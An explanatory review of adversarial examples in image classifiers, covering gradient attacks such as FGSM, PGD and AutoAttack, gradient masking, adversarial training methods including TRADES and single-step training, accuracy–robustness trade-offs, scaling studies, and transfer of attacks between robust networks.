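# Adversarial training, consistency testing and input purification: finding and repairing fragile decision regions in neural networks

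## What is a fragile decision region, and how is one attacked?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network on examples. An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Good classifiers label most new pictures correctly. But in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They managed this for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

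An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. It lies in a fragile region, a set of inputs close to a correctly classified input where the network's answer changes even though the right answer stays the same. Researchers have tried three main ways to deal with these regions. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Consistency testing checks whether predictions agree across inputs or models that should give the same answer. Input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the input reaches the classifier.

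To judge any of these methods, you need to know how an attacker searches for a fragile region, and why a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists. Much of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, with each image made up of 3,072 numbers.

### Scores, loss and the decision boundary

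A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training also uses a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, whereas an attack changes the input to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

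The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie. An input's distance from the boundary is the size of the smallest change that moves it across. For a two-class linear classifier with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the sign of the score decides the class, the straight-line distance is exactly $|s(x)|$ divided by the length of $w$. Deep networks have no such formula, so Szegedy and colleagues posed a minimisation problem, which was to find the smallest change $r$ that makes the network label $x + r$ as a chosen wrong class, and solved it approximately.

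### What the attacker may do

A claim that a network is robust is meaningful only if it specifies what the network is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want the network to output any wrong label or one particular wrong label.

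The attacker's capabilities usually take the form of a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Three norms are common for measuring this change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change can be small in one norm and large in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the change measures about 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, measures 1 in all three norms, which is much larger than the first change in ℓ∞ but much smaller in ℓ1. A defence built for one norm may therefore face changes under another that its designers never considered. An unseen attack is one whose size, norm or kind was not used in building the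 defence.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker can rotate or repaint a picture. They argue that norm budgets are still worth studying because the problem is well defined, and a network that fails in this restricted setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and its defence in full. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one system and uses them unchanged on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to the particular defence.

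Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

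### Following the gradient

White-box attacks mostly rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. This is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The simplest attack uses only the signs of these entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

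$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes little computation because it calculates the gradient only once, at the original image. However, the gradient may change between the original image and the altered one, and the attack doesn't account for this.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to supply the examples for adversarial training. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

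$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the result to the nearest point within the budget.

Consider a single step on pixel values from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. One pixel had the value 120 in the original picture, so the attacker may use anything from 112 to 128. Earlier steps have brought it to 127. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so the step raises it to 129, and the projection cuts it back to 128. A second pixel began at 40, still stands at 40 and has a negative gradient. It moves to 38, which is within its limits, and the projection leaves it alone. Once every pixel has moved, the attacker computes a new gradient at the new picture and goes again. (The projection also keeps values between 0 and 255, so that the result remains a valid image.)

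PGD can end at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Attackers therefore restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

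*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for comparing defences. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, the third is a white-box attack called FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

### Why random noise misses what a gradient finds

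A small calculation shows how much the direction of a change matters. Take a linear score over 3,072 inputs in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the budget be ε = 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the score moves by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

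Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by ε. The individual effects have the same size as before but mostly cancel. The average movement is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The two results differ by a factor of √3072, or about 55. Both changes have the same size in all three norms, so the difference comes entirely from their direction. If the input's score started at 0.5, the aligned change would move the score well past zero, while the random change would need a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations to reach zero.

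*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that this square-root relationship holds for linear classifiers in general. They are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves.

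Szegedy and colleagues had already measured the effect on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, though larger, caused no errors. When they tested it on adversarial examples computed on a larger network, with changes of 0.065, it misclassified them 20.3% of the time.

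Random testing is therefore a poor way to find fragile regions. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

### Why do fragile regions exist?

The calculation above is roughly the first of the two main explanations for why networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with $n$. On this view, the vulnerability is a side effect of building deep networks from nearly linear parts, which engineers do because it makes the networks easier to train.

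Their best evidence was that FGSM works. It is the optimal attack only if the loss is linear over the whole budget, yet with ε = 0.25 on MNIST it produced an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. (This budget is a quarter of the brightness range and far more than 8/255, though people can still read the digits.) They also found that wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches along the gradient direction, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets. Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when a strongly nonlinear network replaced the linear classifier.

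Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the correlation remains positive under the worst change the budget allows. A useful but non-robust feature helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can flip its sign with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn such features whether or not a person could see them.

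Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They chose a new class at random for each picture, added a small perturbation (ℓ2 size at most 0.5) that made an ordinary network output that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, nearly all the labels would look wrong, such as "ship" on a picture of a horse. The researchers then trained a fresh network on this data and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the normal data. The perturbations must have carried information about the new class that also holds for real pictures.

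One objection is that the perturbations might also have carried traces of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small leak of this kind. A second version of their experiment largely addresses this objection. They gave each class the label of the next one in the list, so that whatever a person could see in the picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

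The two accounts disagree about what causes fragility. If linearity is the cause, the remedy is a less linear network, but if the data are the cause, any network trained purely for accuracy will be fragile. A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the data explanation. They rebuilt the training pictures to hold only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them with standard training. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 21.85%, compared with 0% for a network that differed only in being trained on normal pictures. Adversarial training still did much better, at 70.90%.

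Experiments also provide direct evidence against linearity. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that run partly against the gradient at the starting picture, which a linear loss would not permit. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its FGSM version crosses many linear pieces of the network, typically more than a random path does. This refutes the claim that the network is exactly linear around an input, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the network is roughly linear, because neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes.

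The accounts are also similar and compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought attacks transfer because different networks learn similar weights from the same task, while Ilyas and colleagues think attacks transfer because the networks learn similar brittle features. The arithmetic in the first account can explain why small changes add up, and the second account can explain why the network responds to those changes at all.

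Neither explanation covers every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classifies these separately as "adversarial bugs". *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examines why adversarially trained models drop non-robust features and links this to superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions to represent separately.

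Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They sampled inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and estimated that these inputs spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. By the same measure, real pictures of a class spread across about 10. If the inputs the network labels "cat" fill nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher in those with lower dimension, but this is a correlation, and the causal argument so far rests on a simplified model.

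### Why a failed attack proves little

A network is robust on an input only if no change within the budget fools it. Testers cannot try every change, so they run several attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Adding a better attack under the same threat model can lower this figure but cannot raise it, because one successful attack is enough to show that the network is not robust on that input.

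Attacks can also fail on networks that aren't robust. One cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the fragile regions, sometimes by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that the probability of the chosen class was almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss was then zero for nearly every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

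The choice of loss matters even for less extreme networks. Croce and Hein ran the same version of PGD against 43 defended networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% when the attack maximised cross-entropy, and 50.47% when it maximised a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. They also ran the full AutoAttack on over 50 published classifiers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

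In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list signs that an attack failed because the defence masks gradients rather than because the network is robust. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, random sampling may find adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none, or an attack with an unlimited budget may fail on some inputs even though it could replace the whole picture. They studied nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

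In response, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

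## How does adversarial training find fragile regions, and how much does it repair?

Ordinary training lowers the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training first attacks each picture and then lowers the loss on the attacked version, so the corrections go where the network is currently weakest. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula, the min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

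Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ is the change to the picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pictures and their labels. For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause, which is what a white-box attacker looks for. The outer minimization finds weights that make this worst loss as low as possible on average. If the worst loss were close to zero for some picture, no allowed change could fool the network there. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. Several of the method's failures come from that approximation.

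### One batch, step by step

Training works through the pictures in small batches, and each full pass through the training set is an epoch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. One batch then goes as follows:

1. The program adds random noise within the budget to every picture, which gives the attack a starting point.
2. It freezes the weights and runs seven PGD steps on each picture.
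3. It freezes the attacked pictures, computes their loss against the original labels, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. It discards the attacked pictures. When the same pictures come round in the next epoch, the attack starts again against the new weights.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a horse a 0.95 probability of being a horse. The loss is about 0.05, so ordinary training would barely adjust the weights. If the attack lowers that probability to 0.2, the loss on the altered picture is about 1.6, and step 3 adjusts the weights much more.

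Step 3 treats the worst change as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this if the loss function is smooth and the maximum is exact. The gradient of the loss at the worst point then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

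Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, note that an attack with N steps makes training roughly N times slower. They give the training time for the original CIFAR-10 network as about 80 hours.

### What the search reveals and what it misses

Running the inner search many times on one picture roughly maps the fragile region around it. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima of the loss that were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the changes leading to them were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. A picture therefore has a great many distinct adversarial versions, and teaching the network the right answer for one does not correct its answers for the others, which is one reason to rerun the attack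 in every epoch.

On adversarially trained networks, the same search ended at much lower losses. The repair was large on MNIST. An ordinary network classified 6.4% of digits correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, while the adversarially trained one classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack in the study, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

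The size of the network limits how much training can repair. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each training picture, not just the pictures themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every input, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

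PGD can also miss the worst change within the budget, so a low loss on attacked pictures doesn't guarantee that the model is robust within that budget. It searches only around training pictures, and only for changes of the size and norm that the developer chose. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, states that the model will be as robust as the attack it was trained on.

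### How TRADES differs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The two add up to the robust error. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

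$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \right]$$

The loss $L$ measures the error on the unaltered picture. $D$ measures how far the network's output on the altered picture $x'$ differs from its output on the original. Implementations usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. β is the weight of the second term, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ.

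The attack in the Mądry objective searches for the change that makes the correct label least likely, while the attack in TRADES searches for the change that moves the output furthest from its original value, whether or not that value was correct. If the network labels a cat as a dog and keeps doing so under every allowed change, the second term is small, and only the first term acts to correct the mistake. A developer can therefore adjust accuracy and stability separately. Because the second term doesn't use labels, it also works on unlabelled pictures.

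The inner search starts from the original picture plus a tiny amount of random noise. At the original picture, the difference in outputs and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES with β = 6 had 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.92% clean accuracy. In the same comparison, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% robust accuracy and 87.30% clean accuracy. Extending the attack on TRADES to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%, but running the same attack for longer is a much weaker check than trying a different one.

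### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

The attack takes up most of the training time, so the obvious way to speed up training is to replace PGD with FGSM, which needs only one step. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

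Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes how robustness usually grows during the first epochs and then vanishes within a few iterations. In the runs that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports, accuracy suddenly rose against FGSM and fell against ten-step PGD around epoch 13. A developer who monitored only FGSM would have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

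Wong and colleagues found that a small change to the attack could prevent the collapse. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Start of the single-step attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point in the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
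| A random point in the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point in the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both networks that collapsed had trained only on extreme changes. When FGSM starts at the original picture and takes a full step, it moves nearly every pixel by exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16 has the same effect from any starting point, because even a pixel that starts at −8 reaches +8. With a random start and a step of 10, a pixel that starts at −5 ends at +5, so the network also trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues concluded that the collapsed networks had overfitted to the extreme changes.

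Stopping before the collapse also improved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The network that started from the original picture then had 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy.

Wong and colleagues claimed that their single-step version was as effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates their results. With the same engineering speed-ups, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy, 4.6 percentage points above their best single-step result, but took 69 minutes rather than 12.

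Random starts don't remove the danger of collapse at larger budgets either. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested N-FGSM, a single-step method with added noise, on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 22.68% at the smallest budget, close to the 23.78% of ten-step PGD training, but fell to 0.00% at the largest. Adding a penalty meant to prevent the collapse raised accuracy at the largest budget to 3.46%, but even PGD training reached only 4.13% there.

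It is less clear why the collapse happens than how to avoid it. The 2022 paper on catastrophic overfitting suggests that the cause lies in the data, since adding features that predict the label well but are easy to flip can cause the collapse. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learn brittle features because those features help predict the label.

### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

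In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that during multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks partway through and then declines. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary image training, running for longer seldom does much harm to test accuracy. Robust overfitting is more gradual than the single-step collapse, and the network keeps a good part of its robustness.

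Here the inner search may be working well. Adversarial training repairs the region around each training picture, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 of those. A large network can eventually fit the attacked versions of these pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and keep the weights from the best one. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the gains reported for later methods. Some of those methods may have outperformed the baseline only because it was trained for too long.

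Another remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, so that the solution doesn't depend on exact weights. In a comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), it reached 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a small network. More training data also helps, because the network sees each image fewer times.

### When the weights learn to defeat the attack

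Catastrophic overfitting is one case of a more general problem. Training can lower the loss on attacked pictures either by removing the fragile regions or by bending the loss surface so that the attack no longer finds them. If the inner attack is weak, bending the surface is often easier, and the result is gradient masking.

In 2017, Florian Tramèr and others showed that single-step training can converge to a degenerate solution in which the attack produces harmless examples. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from separately trained networks, so changing the weights of the network in training can't weaken those examples. The method made networks more resistant to transfer attacks, but Mądry and colleagues report that PGD still reliably defeats them in the white-box setting.

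A stronger inner attack, with several steps and a random start, makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that networks trained with TRADES can look more robust than they are. Developers therefore need to test with a different attack from the one used in training, and AutoAttack is now used for this.

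### What robustness costs in accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of unattacked images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy directly by varying β on a smaller network. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53%. At β = 1 they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising β from 1 to 5 thus added about six points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by more than five. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

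The size of the accuracy loss also depends on which networks are compared. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares published robust networks with ordinary ones, warns that general accuracy statistics mix different architectures, so they can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some robust networks also had more training data than an ordinary network trained on the standard set.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data, robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about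 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn +0.03 into −0.03, which makes a classifier that uses the average wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, robustness lowers accuracy without an attack by about five percentage points, however much data the developer has.

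Zhang and colleagues constructed a more extreme example, in which inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. A classifier can label every unaltered input correctly and still have a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always move an input into a neighboring interval. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

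These examples prove that a conflict can exist, but they do not prove that it exists for photographs. In the stripe example, the right answer changes within the budget, so there are no fragile regions to repair. With photographs, people can usually still name the object after an attack at 8/255. Some function is therefore both accurate and robust on most photographs, and the practical question is whether training can find it.

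Part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to come from limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label extra pictures, then trains a robust network on them along with the original data. The robust network is trained to match the labels of the ordinary network, which is more accurate, on both attacked and unattacked versions of the extra pictures.

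Others change the training procedure. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two copies of the same network side by side, one on ordinary pictures and one on adversarial examples. A third, global copy keeps a running average of their weights. After 75 of the 120 epochs, the procedure begins to copy the averaged weights back into both networks at regular intervals, so that they don't drift too far apart. Each copy can have its own learning rate and settings, which isn't possible when one network has to minimise both losses at once. The finished classifier is the global copy, so it's no larger than a normal one. (A variant with three copies also trains against ℓ2 changes.)

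On CIFAR-10, with a small network, ResNet-18, *Generalist++* reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for plain adversarial training. With a larger network it reached 91.03% and 52.91%, compared with 87.32% and 46.11%. Both figures improved, so plain adversarial training had been sacrificing more clean accuracy than necessary. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where ResNet-50 gained 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 under attack. There is still a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, since another method in the ResNet-18 comparison was more robust, at 48.32%, but had a clean accuracy of only 82.00%.

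The evidence suggests that the amount of clean accuracy lost by making a network robust is not fixed, but no method covered here has eliminated the loss on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget.

### What data and computing power have bought

The largest improvements have come from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far scale could improve robustness on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has too few images for this, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones for each run. They made seven versions of the synthetic data, ranging in quality from poor to very good.

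They then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results (α and β are unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight). The first term shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and the second does the same as $D$ grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are, so more realistic pictures make each additional picture more useful and also lower $E$.

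With good synthetic data, the best use of a given amount of computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too large for its dataset. It had 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more data, and it reached 71.59%. A network trained without any real CIFAR-10 pictures reached 71.7%. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy.

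This is a big advance on 2017, when accuracy was 45.8% under the weaker PGD attack and 87.3% on clean inputs. More data and better training raised both numbers, which bears on the accuracy dispute. Clean accuracy was still below the nearly 100% that the best ordinary networks reach.

The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends about a billionfold beyond the evidence. I would put little weight on the exact ceiling, but scaling alone would be impractical even if the compute estimate is off by a factor of a thousand.

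To find out what the ceiling might mean, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures (of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, which would give them 90.46% overall if they labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, very near the forecast ceiling. They did clearly better on the unattacked versions of the same pictures, so the attack had affected people too.

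They classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the human raters and the network chose the same new label, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed no clear object. These pictures fall outside the definition of a fragile region because the right answer has changed. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

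The study was small, and the raters were all on the team. The 90% human score doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them, because the attack targeted the network. The score also probably depends on which network AutoAttack targeted, since earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often. But the conclusion that some of the remaining failures are faults in the test doesn't depend on the exact figure. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid pictures. If so, step 3 teaches the network to label a picture that looks like a deer as a horse.

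In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A month later, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks in that category, published from 2018 to 2024, so the record was two years old, though RobustBench only ranks networks that researchers submit. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255, and *VanillaBench* counted 30 networks. At that budget, Wang and colleagues measured 38.14% robust accuracy for a standard adversarially trained network and 39.76% for the best version of their own, so the problem is also far from solved on larger pictures.

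### Why might the method work?

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed an explanation in *Feature Purification* (2020). They studied a two-layer network on artificial data, in which each input combines a few patterns from a long list, plus noise. They proved that ordinary training makes each hidden unit respond mainly to one pattern and weakly to many others. Normal inputs contain only a few patterns, so the weak responses hardly matter. But an attacker can make a tiny change that triggers all the weak responses at once, and their effects add up, as in the earlier calculation with 3,072 aligned inputs.

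On this theory, adversarial training removes the faint mixture but leaves the main pattern in place, so the network keeps most of what it had learned and its weights need only a modest correction. Ilyas and colleagues hold that brittle features are useful for the task, whereas on this theory the brittleness is a by-product of how ordinary training builds up otherwise good features.

The proof covers only the simplified setting, and photographs are not sparse combinations from a known list. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports Tsipras and colleagues' finding that real networks trained with PGD tend to use only features strongly correlated with the correct label. This finding is compatible with the proof, but it would also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

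### Robust networks as sources of attacks

If adversarially trained networks rely on similar features, an attack on one might work well on another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this on ImageNet in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. To reduce computation, they used a training method that gets both the attack step and the weight update from one gradient computation.

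The main transfer test used a subset of these. Awad and colleagues computed attacks on four small architectures and ran them unchanged on eight larger ones, with 2,000 pictures and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
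| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks from adversarially trained networks were more effective than attacks from ordinary networks, by about six points against ordinary targets and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training helped targets resist attacks from ordinary networks, but adversarially trained targets did worse than ordinary ones against attacks from other adversarially trained networks.

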